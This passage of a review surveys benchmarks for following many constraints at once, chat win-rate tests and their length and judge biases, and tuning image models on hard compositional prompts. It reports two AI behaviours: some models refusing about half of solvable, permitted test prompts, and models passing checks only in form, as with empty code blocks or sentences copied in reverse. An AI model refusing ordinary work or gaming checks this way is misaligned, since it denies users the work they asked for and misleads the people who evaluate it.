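Harada and colleagues ran a similar test on programming, StyleMBPP, with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 96% of the rules when given one at a time, but followed all six together in only 1% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Most of Claude's failures came from a rule limiting lines to 79 characters, which it followed 97% of the time when that was the only rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. Another rule requires a licence notice, whose long sentences may break the limit. Rules that are easy to follow separately can evidently conflict, and averaging the single-rule scores would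 not predict this.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva extended the range to 12 constraints in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026. In one sample prompt, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter e, has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The 36 constraint types also include stranger ones, such as sentence lengths that form a palindrome. A program draws constraints at random, rejects contradictory combinations, and checks each answer.

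The last column of this table gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model's whole-prompt score is below 50%.

| Model | Per constraint, one given | Per constraint, eight given | Whole prompt below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 |
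| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.3% | 45.9% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 42.7% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.8% | 44.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models drop below 50% at three constraints or fewer. But some of these limits reflect the test conditions. Most models had 4,096 tokens for their reasoning and answer combined, and some ran out before finishing. Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three constraints to five with more tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable prompts that they failed.

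Adding constraints reduced compliance with some requirements much more than with others. Models wrote the right number of paragraphs almost every time when that was the only constraint, but only 40% of the time across all prompts. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 90% overall. Success rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on wording. Vasileva found that they fell fastest for constraints that a model has to keep track of throughout the answer, such as never repeating a word.

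The programs also passed some answers that met the constraints only in form. In 82% of the answers that met a constraint on the number of code blocks, the model left code blocks empty. Llama 3.1 405B often produced palindromic sentence lengths by copying its first few sentences in reverse order. On one prompt that asked for palindromic sentence lengths, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and counted its sentences, but it was off by one word in two places and failed.

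### Why more prompts succeed than the p^k rule predicts

With eight constraints per prompt, the 15 models together met 40.7% of the constraints. Under the p^k rule, they would have fully satisfied 0.08% of the prompts, but they fully satisfied 5.7%, about 75 times as many.

Pooling the models accounts for part of the excess. GPT-5.5's own rate of 80.2% predicts a whole-prompt score of 17%, which would raise the average to 1.1% even if the other 14 models always failed. Applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging gives 1.5%.

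Links between constraints account for more. Vasileva's average correlation between two failures is only 0.067, but its effect adds up because eight constraints form 28 pairs. The beta-binomial model, one of the methods Harada and colleagues used to predict scores, represents these links by letting the success rate vary from prompt to prompt. With each language model's own success rate and a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, it predicts 2.7%, a little under half of the measured score.

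The rest may come from failures that affect a whole answer at once. Vasileva computed the correlations for each model and took the median across models, so a few models with strongly linked failures would barely change the median. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably one of these models. It put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program checked its reasoning along with its answer, and the combined text failed many constraints at once. If all its failures were of this kind, it would fully satisfy 30% of eight-constraint prompts and add 2 points to the average by itself. Refusals have a similar effect, because a refusal fails most constraints in the prompt.

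Lucky draws of easy constraints can't explain the excess if constraints are mixed at random. Suppose models meet half of the constraint types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The four equally likely pairs (easy–easy, easy–hard, hard–easy and hard–hard) succeed 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the time, which averages to 25%, exactly what p^k gives for p = 50% and k = 2. Easy prompts raise the score above p^k only if easy constraints appear together more often than chance. The filter for contradictions might cause this, since it rejects about 82% of random draws of eight. A topic that makes every constraint easier would have the same effect.

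Vasileva also reports that, for every number of constraints up to 11, models satisfy all the constraints more often than expected if failures were independent. The largest excess, 26 points, occurs with one constraint. Independence can't matter with a single constraint, so that excess must come from the baseline, which appears to use each constraint's average success rate over prompts with any number of constraints. That average is too low for prompts with few constraints, so the comparison mixes the effect of linked failures with the effect of each constraint being harder to follow when there are more of them.

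Her conclusion that failures are nearly independent therefore holds for most pairs of constraints, but not for whole prompts with eight of them.

### Phase transition or smooth decline

Vasileva calls the collapse of the whole-prompt score a phase transition. In physics and computer science, the term usually means an abrupt change at a critical value. In random logic puzzles, for instance, adding rules rarely makes a large puzzle unsolvable until the density of rules reaches a threshold, after which almost every large puzzle is unsolvable.

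Her own fitted curves show no such threshold. With k constraints, the two scores are approximately

per-constraint score = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

whole-prompt score = e^(−0.376k) + 0.3%

The second formula gives 69% for one constraint, 5.2% for eight and 1.4% for twelve, close to the measured scores of 70.7%, 5.7% and 1.4%. Each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes. The score drops by the most percentage points between one constraint and two, and there is no unusual change at five or six, where Vasileva locates the breakdown.

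An average over 15 models could hide sharp drops that occur at different numbers of constraints. But the p^k predictions based on GPT-5.5's own rates also decline gradually, at 98%, 92%, 80%, 67%, 60%, 40%, 29% and 17% for one to eight constraints. The limit of seven depends on the 50% cutoff. By the same calculation, someone who needs 90% reliability could give GPT-5.5 only two constraints.

Vasileva uses the term for the growing gap between the two scores and attributes the gap to multiplication alone. A smooth exponential describes this growth just as well and is more useful to developers, because it doesn't imply that prompts below the threshold are safe.

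### Plans, corrections and retries

If lower reliability on each constraint causes the decline, a better-organized attempt should not help much. Vasileva tested this on three models by asking them to plan before writing. Compared with a control prompt of the same length, planning had no consistent effect on the 50% limit, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with planning. Asking models to check and revise their answers raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven constraints to eight.

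Three other models each made five attempts at a prompt, which counted as a success if any attempt passed. This raised the whole-prompt score by at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, the score would have risen by 51 to 54 points. The five answers nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Extra attempts therefore help much less than a model's average success rate suggests.

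### Constraints spread over a document

ManyIFEval and Constraint Saturation Evaluation apply every constraint to the whole answer. In a long document, a constraint often applies to only one part, and *LIFT* tests this case. Each task provides a topic and an outline, and most of the constraints each apply to a single section. For example, one task about the ice hockey world championships requires the history section to be in German, cover the first official tournament, and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A program or a judge model checks each constraint only against its section.

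The benchmark has 784 tasks with up to 80 constraints each. Scores are weighted averages over constraints, so they resemble per-requirement scores. The table gives these weighted scores for the sparsest and densest sets of short documents, and for tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole text.

| Model | Few constraints per section | Most constraints per section | No outline |
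|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 93% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 97% | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 71% | 47% | 71% |

*LIFT* also separates the constraints in a section from those elsewhere in the document. When the number of constraints in a section was held fixed, each step up in constraint density elsewhere lowered that section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can evidently work on one section at a time with little interference from the rest.

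Even so, under the p^k rule, a model that meets 95% of constraints would meet all 40 constraints in a document only 13% of the time.

The tasks without an outline have far fewer constraints, but all the leading models do much worse on them. The missing outline explains little of this gap, because following the outline is worth 10% of the score on the other tasks, which could add only about 3 points for a model that would otherwise score 71%. A more plausible reason is that a model has many more chances to break a constraint, such as a letter-case rule, when the constraint applies to a whole document rather than one paragraph. If so, the number of constraints in a prompt is a poor guide to its difficulty unless we also know how much text each one covers.

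One weakness of *LIFT* is its judge, Gemma 4 31B, which reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations (1 would be perfect agreement). The pipeline also doesn't check a task's constraints against one another. The hockey example shows the risk, because a German text would normally use the word "Turnier".

### Constraints spread over a conversation

A user may set one condition in the first message of a conversation and another three messages later. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF (November 2026) to find out whether models fail because they forget the early conditions or because there are too many conditions. Each task in its main set has one to three IFBench constraints spread over four to ten user messages, and a program checks the final answer. A second set has up to 20 requirements per task on matters such as tone, audience or persona, and language models judge most of them. The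 table shows scores averaged across the 14 models.

| Kind of constraint | Constraints per task | Per constraint | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-checked | 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Program-checked | 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| Program-checked | 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |
| Tone, content and similar | 1–3 | 87.1% | 75.7% |
| Tone, content and similar | 4–6 | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Tone, content and similar | 7–9 | 92.5% | 64.5% |
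| Tone, content and similar | 10–14 | 88.6% | 42.1% |
| Tone, content and similar | 15–20 | 84.2% | 28.3% |

Conversation length had no detectable effect on the success rate. Each extra user message changed it by +0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from later ones. The number of constraints mattered much more than length, just as compositional load mattered more than prompt length for most skills in image prompts. Length may still matter in much longer conversations, since Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy falls over 50 turns.

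In ComplexIF, unlike in Vasileva's test, the success rate per constraint did not fall as constraints were added. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three hard constraints is much less likely to pass this filter than a task with one, so the constraints in tasks with more of them are probably easier. ComplexIF may therefore understate how much each added constraint interferes with the others.

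Models score 3 points above the p^k rule's prediction with two constraints and 6 points above it with three, probably because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Xu and colleagues studied this on 1,168 tasks. No model solved 421 of them, and every model solved 46.

The kind of constraint mattered more than the number. Models fully satisfied tasks with seven to nine requirements about tone or content five times as often as tasks with three program-checked constraints. A model that can satisfy only two or three IFBench constraints may therefore be able to handle a larger number of ordinary requests.

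### Stronger models and real requests

Under the p^k rule, a model that meets every constraint in half of its prompts fails 13% of individual constraints if each prompt has five, 6.7% if each has ten and 3.4% if each has twenty. Keeping that success rate with twice as many constraints therefore requires roughly halving the failure rate. On ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints, GPT-4o failed 15% of constraints, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, failed 2%.

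Constraint Saturation Evaluation shows similar progress on harder constraints. The limit rose from two constraints for GPT-5.2 to seven for GPT-5.5, and from three for Claude Opus 4.6 to six for Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 also refused less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 had four times as many tokens as its predecessor, so better instruction following explains only part of the improvement.

On ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 48.4%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.2%, barely above Sonnet 4.5 at 25.6%. The other nine models, all open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS families, scored between 11.9% and 28.8%. Reasoning helped more than size, since letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%, while going from the 4-billion-parameter version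 to the 27-billion one added only about 7 points.

Whether these limits matter in practice depends on how many constraints people set, and none of the four studies counts the constraints in real requests. Vasileva estimates that deployed systems typically combine two to six high-level constraints, such as format, length, tone and safety rules, but cites no data. If the estimate is right, many real prompts fall in the range where whole-prompt scores decline quickly on difficult constraints. But the 14 models in ComplexIF still satisfied about 72% of tasks with four to six requirements about tone and content.

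## Chat win rates on short open-ended requests

Constraint tests need conditions that a judge can check one at a time, but many chatbot requests have none. Someone who asks how to wrap a present neatly, for example, wants a clear, useful answer, which could take many forms. Developers therefore often score chat models by win rate, where a judge compares each answer to another model's answer to the same request.

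### Why developers adopted preference tests

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noticed that people strongly preferred tuned chat models to the base models they were built on, even though the two scored nearly the same on standard knowledge tests. The researchers asked LLaMA-13B, a base model, for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. It mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, the same model tuned on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

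Zheng and colleagues introduced two tests to capture this difference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4's choice of the better answer matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, so researchers could use a model in place of human raters.

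AlpacaEval has 805 requests from five earlier datasets. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one it wrote itself. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives some typical prompts: "What is the capital of Australia?", "How do I wrap a present neatly?" and "Can you write code?" More than 20 of the 805 requests are for recipes, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. The average prompt is 165 characters long, or roughly 30 words.

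The question about Australia sets one checkable requirement, and the one about presents sets none beyond staying on topic. MT-Bench is more demanding. One of its questions asks for a blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge still gives the rewrite a single overall grade, so a charming post that breaks the rule can score well.

### Length bias and its correction

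Judges tend to rate long answers higher. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded copy in front of the original. The padded answers contained nothing new, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated 21 of the 23 higher than the originals, while GPT-4 did so for only two.

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval also depends on how much detail it is told to give. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's answers under different instructions with its own standard answers. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

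Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + ψg)

Here θ is the model's overall strength, d is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, g is the difficulty of the request, and φ and ψ are fitted weights. The tanh function makes each increase in length matter less than the last. Setting d to zero and averaging over all 805 requests gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

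The correction doesn't make the requests harder or remove the influence of other features, such as a confident tone or neat formatting.

### The imitation models of 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about such ratings in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, several groups were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting near parity with it. Gudibande and colleagues trained similar models of up to 13 billion parameters, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

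Results were very different on tests with known answers. This table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

General imitation did not improve results on tests of coding and general knowledge, and it made both models worse at factual questions. Training on similar questions closed about 64% of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, so imitation could teach a specific task, but its benefits didn't extend to other tasks.

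The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. Crowd workers who lacked expertise or time to check could easily mistake a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

Easy prompts are only part of the explanation. Gudibande and colleagues left coding requests out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't assess them reliably, and they called for a set of very difficult prompts. But Natural Questions prompts are also short and simple, and they exposed the weakness because answers were scored on whether they were right.

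### Tülu 3 after DPO

Preference tuning can produce a gap between tests similar to the one seen in the imitation models. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4% to 33.5%. The odds of a win rose by a factor of 3.6, while the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6 on IFEval and 1.3 on IFBench.

The 405-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. Lambert and colleagues report that DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4% to 49.8% but raised its IFEval score only from 82.4% to 85.0%. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%.

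The AlpacaEval gain was probably larger partly because tuning and testing favored the same kinds of answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer in most of the training pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, judged the test. Lambert and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to guide development. The rise is good evidence that the answers became more appealing to a GPT-4 judge, but weak evidence that the model became three times as good at doing what people ask.

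### SimPO on three tests

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested the same tuned models on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult and mostly technical requests. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [a(preferred) − a(rejected)] − m)

where a is the average log probability per token of an answer and m is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Using the average instead of the total stops the model from gaining simply by favouring longer answers.

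The table shows scores before and after SimPO. The "Instruct" models had already been tuned by their developers, and Meng and colleagues did the initial supervised tuning of the other two.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% → 21.5% | 1.3% → 16.6% | 6.3 → 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% → 22.0% | 3.3% → 23.4% | 6.6 → 7.7 |
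| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% → 32.1% | 12.6% → 21.0% | 7.5 → 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% → 44.7% | 22.3% → 33.8% | 8.1 → 8.0 |

MT-Bench scores reflected the improvement in the weaker models but not in the stronger ones. After tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct won about 50% more comparisons on Arena-Hard, but its MT-Bench score fell by 0.1. Meng and colleagues tuned this model with nine methods in all, and the original and all nine tuned versions scored between 7.9 and 8.3 on MT-Bench. A developer who used only MT-Bench would have concluded that none of the methods did much.

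MT-Bench behaved like a saturated test here, even though the average score was 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark is small and its answers are graded one at a time. A judge that scores two good answers separately may give both an 8, even if it would pick one as slightly better when made to choose between them.

AlpacaEval's prompts are also easy, but the benchmark didn't understate the gains in the same way. A win rate against a strong opponent can keep rising long after all the answers are acceptable. Compared with Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval showed larger gains for the two Instruct models and smaller gains for the other two, so these results don't show that easy chat prompts generally inflate or hide improvement.

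SimPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.7% to 50.7%, but none of the three tests would reveal this drop. Only about 24 of AlpacaEval's 805 requests involve mathematics, so even a large loss there would barely affect the win rate. Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the GSM8K drop, including the training data and a mismatch in how the test formatted its prompts.

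### How Arena-Hard selected its prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. After removing duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts not in English, they sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

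- a specific request
- specialist knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world use

Li and colleagues kept prompts that scored at least 6 points, dropped topics that averaged below 5, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. For example, "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0, a question about who was US president in 1975 scores 4, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.

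A benchmark separates two models when their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Easy prompts can't be the main reason for MT-Bench's low separation, since AlpacaEval's prompts are at least as easy.

Comparing selected prompts with random ones from the same source better isolates the effect of selection. Confident agreement in this table scores each pair of models +1 if the test and Chatbot Arena's human votes both clearly separate them in the same order, −1 if both clearly separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. Most of IFBench's prompts come from the WildChat collection.

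| Prompts | Pairs separated | Confident agreement | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from Chatbot Arena, selected | 80.5% | 84.2% | 0.95 |
| 500 from Chatbot Arena, random (two samples) | 74.7%, 76.3% | 57.5%, 66.1% | 0.65, 0.73 |
| 250 from WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 0.92 |
| 250 from WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 0.46 |

Selecting the prompts made the models slightly easier to tell apart and brought their ranking much closer to people's. Random prompts still produced clear winners, but often not the ones people chose. This is probably because, when both answers to an easy request are correct, the judge chooses by style, and its style preferences differ from people's.

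Style also affects scores on hard prompts. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. After they corrected for length and formatting, the model scored slightly lower with the instruction than without it.

### WildBench and the 8-billion-parameter model

Over 57% of Arena-Hard's requests involve programming, and Lin and colleagues wanted hard requests without that concentration. They had three language models rate the difficulty of each request in WildChat. They discarded those that all three rated easy, sampled the rest to match WildChat's mix of subjects, and reviewed the results by hand. The final 1,024 requests average 979 characters, about six times as long as AlpacaEval's.

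WildBench also reintroduces separate requirements, through a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each request. The judge consults the checklist before grading. For an essay on the G20 summit, the questions cover whether the text exceeds 1,200 words, sounds poetic, includes factual data, discusses young people and refers to ancient Indian history.

Models rank quite differently on the harder tests. These figures are from Lin and colleagues (2024). The WildBench grades are rescaled, and higher is better.

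| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 41.1% | 60.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 60.4% | 63.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.0% | 82.6% | 64.7 |

On AlpacaEval, the small tuned model beats both Claude 3 Opus and a 70-billion-parameter model almost nine times its size, but it comes last on the other two tests. Tuning did help on hard requests. It raised the small model's WildBench score from 45.7 to 53.9, which closed more than half of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter model but did not put the small model ahead, as the AlpacaEval results suggest.

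Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and partly to its instructions to the judge. The two Llama models performed about equally well on requests for information and creative writing, and requests for information make up over half of AlpacaEval.

The discrepancy was larger for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that Meng and colleagues tuned. The tuned model scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 17 points above GPT-4 Turbo, but 59.1% on Arena-Hard, more than 23 points below GPT-4 Turbo. In Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, tuning moved it from 36th place to 25th.

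### Chat tests in 2025 and 2026

The models in these comparisons are now old, but newer models are evaluated on later versions of the same tests. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult requests and a separate set of 250 creative writing tasks, and repeated its experiments on AlpacaEval. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (October 2026) examined how Arena-Hard's results change with the judge.

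Harder material is also harder to judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistent LLM judges' verdicts are. When GPT-5-Chat gave verdicts without explanations, its inconsistency score rose from 0.15 on an easy set to 0.45 on a hard one. The score rose much more for precise instruction following (0.23 to 0.58) than for mathematics (0.13 to 0.19).

*RubricEval* (2026) tested whether models acting as judges can tell if an answer meets a given requirement. Strong open models were about 90% accurate on the easy cases, but even commercial models struggled on the hard ones. "Hard" here means hard to judge, and a simple prompt can produce two answers that are hard to tell apart. Still, a developer who replaces easy prompts with hard ones may also need a better judge, because extra noise in the judgments could cancel some of the benefit.

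### The case for easy prompts

Many real requests are easy. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo label 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, only 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities, and just over half had three or fewer. Arena-Hard therefore leaves out the great majority of those prompts. Chatbot Arena visitors may also ask harder questions than ordinary users, since some come to test the models.

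A request that scores low on those qualities can still be hard to answer well. Li and colleagues' low-scoring topics include flirting by text message, where a good reply needs tact more than technical accuracy. They acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

Tone and helpfulness are worth measuring for their own sake. Vicuna's answer about bond purchases was far more useful than LLaMA's, but the knowledge tests of the time could not show the difference. Even the imitation models followed instructions much better than their base models and produced less toxic text.

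Scores on easy prompts can also predict people's preferences well. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval scores and Chatbot Arena ratings. This strongly supports using AlpacaEval to compare models of widely different quality, but it is much weaker support for trusting a high score from a model tuned to score well with a similar judge, as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma shows.

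## Training and testing on hard prompts

Developers can tune and test models on hard prompts instead of easy ones. Pyatkin and colleagues found that language models learned more from training prompts with up to five or six constraints than from prompts with three or fewer. Two projects tried something similar with image models and reported gains. But hard prompts have their own measurement problems, which affect how much those gains mean.

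### CompAlign

*CompAlign* (Wan and Chang, 2025) uses 900 prompts written from templates that combine counts, positions and attributes. Each prompt specifies the number of objects and the position of each. The five layouts have 180 prompts each and range from two objects side by side to two rows of three. GPT-4o mini answers one yes-or-no question per object, covering its presence, position and any specified colour or texture. The score is the share of objects that pass.

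The same answers supplied the training signal. An image counted as good if more than half of its objects passed, and as bad otherwise. Tuning then made good images more likely and bad ones less likely, using a method that *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* developed for human judgments of single images. The signal is coarse because an image with four of its six objects right counts as good, and the model gets no information about which two were wrong.

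Wan and Chang tuned two old models and tested them on the 10% of prompts they had left out of training. This table gives the scores in per cent.

| Layout | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two side by side | 54.0 → 63.9 | 63.2 → 68.8 |
| One in front of another | 50.0 → 61.1 | 61.1 → 61.1 |
| Three in a row | 44.4 → 43.1 | 43.1 → 54.2 |
| Two rows of two | 35.0 → 31.7 | 31.7 → 35.0 |
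| Two rows of three | 33.3 → 35.2 | 29.4 → 41.8 |
| All prompts | 43.3 → 46.9 | 46.3 → 53.1 |

Wan and Chang say the improvement is especially large on complex prompts. That fits Stable Diffusion 2, which gained 12 points on six-object prompts, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved almost entirely on two-object prompts. Each layout has only about 18 test prompts, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

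The training images came from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which score above 80% on this test. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating better models. Karthik and colleagues found such an effect when they tuned SDXL on new pictures with random labels, but CompAlign has no comparable control.

Tuning on simpler prompts did worse. Huang and colleagues had released six versions of Stable Diffusion 2 tuned on T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts mostly involve no more than two objects. On CompAlign, all six scored below the untuned model, at 41.4% to 45.4%. The version tuned on colours fell from 40.3% to 28.7% on prompts about coloured objects. Both the training methods and the prompts differ, so this comparison can't show that hard prompts made the difference.

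Questions about one object at a time also don't test whether the objects appear together. Wan and Chang noticed that strong image models sometimes put each object in a separate scene, like a collage, which satisfies every question. They had GPT-4o judge whether the objects appeared together in a natural scene. Among the five best models, the share of images that passed ranged from 40% to 72%. They did not run this check on their tuned models.

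### CAST

Having found that PickScore barely tracks GenEval 2's requirements, Yu and Lu designed CAST to reward those requirements directly. It modifies Flow-GRPO as follows:

1. A program combines random objects, counts, attributes and spatial relations into a prompt, and writes a question for each requirement.
2. The model draws 16 images for the prompt.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B scores every requirement in every image, as in Soft-TIFA.
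4. CAST compares each image with the group, as GRPO does, but separately for each requirement.
5. A map of the judge's attention shows which part of the image relates to each requirement, and the update acts most strongly there.

Suppose one image has the right count but the wrong positions, and another has the reverse. Their average scores are equal, so Flow-GRPO treats the images alike. CAST reinforces the count in the first image and the positions in the second.

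Yu and Lu checked that none of their 1,024 training prompts appears in GenEval 2. CAST and Flow-GRPO used the same 128 of these training prompts, and each generated 2,048 images. The table gives average percentage scores on all 800 GenEval 2 prompts. These are much closer to per-requirement than to whole-prompt scores, since FLUX.2-dev's geometric mean in Mun and colleagues' tests was only 42.1%.

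| Method | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.16 | 78.02 |
| Imitating the best 3 of 64 of its own images | 83.93 | 79.29 |
| Flow-GRPO, aesthetic reward | 81.85 | 77.90 |
| Flow-GRPO, average GenEval 2 reward | 84.54 | 79.59 |
| CAST | 85.95 | 80.81 |

CAST raised each model's score by 2.8 points, removing 17% of FLUX.2-dev's errors and 13% of Qwen-Image-2512's. Flow-GRPO gained about half as much with the same judge. Rewarding attractiveness instead did not help. The imitation method generated 32 times as many images as CAST and gained less than half as much.

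The headline result comes from a subset of 50 hard prompts, on which CAST's gain was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 times for Qwen-Image-2512. On all 800 prompts, the ratios were 2.0 and 1.8, so focusing on hard prompts increased CAST's relative advantage only for Qwen-Image-2512. The ratios also don't show how large the gains were. For FLUX.2-dev on the full test, CAST gained 2.8 points and Flow-GRPO gained 1.4.

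Separate rewards explain only part of CAST's lead. On FLUX.2-dev, they raised the score from Flow-GRPO's 84.54% to 85.12%, and adding the attention maps raised it to 85.95%. When Yu and Lu shuffled the maps so that each requirement was paired with another requirement's map, the score was 85.00%. The maps evidently help because they mark the right part of the picture.

Yu and Lu built the new training prompts to mirror the structure of GenEval 2 prompts, much as Flow-GRPO's original training prompts came from GenEval's templates. The result shows that a model can improve on new combinations of familiar types of requirement. Prompts with a different structure would be a stronger test.

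Training on hard prompts may also work better after training on easier ones. A weak model may fail every attempt at a prompt with ten requirements, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text to Image Generation* (Wang, 2026) reports that moving from easy to hard prompts works better than sampling them at random. The method improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 by an average of 11.7% across five benchmarks, including GenEval and DPG-Bench.

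### How the hard prompts were chosen

To find the hard subset, Yu and Lu used the untuned FLUX.2-dev to generate 64 images for each GenEval 2 prompt. They kept the 100 prompts whose scores varied most from image to image, then selected the 50 of those with the lowest average scores.

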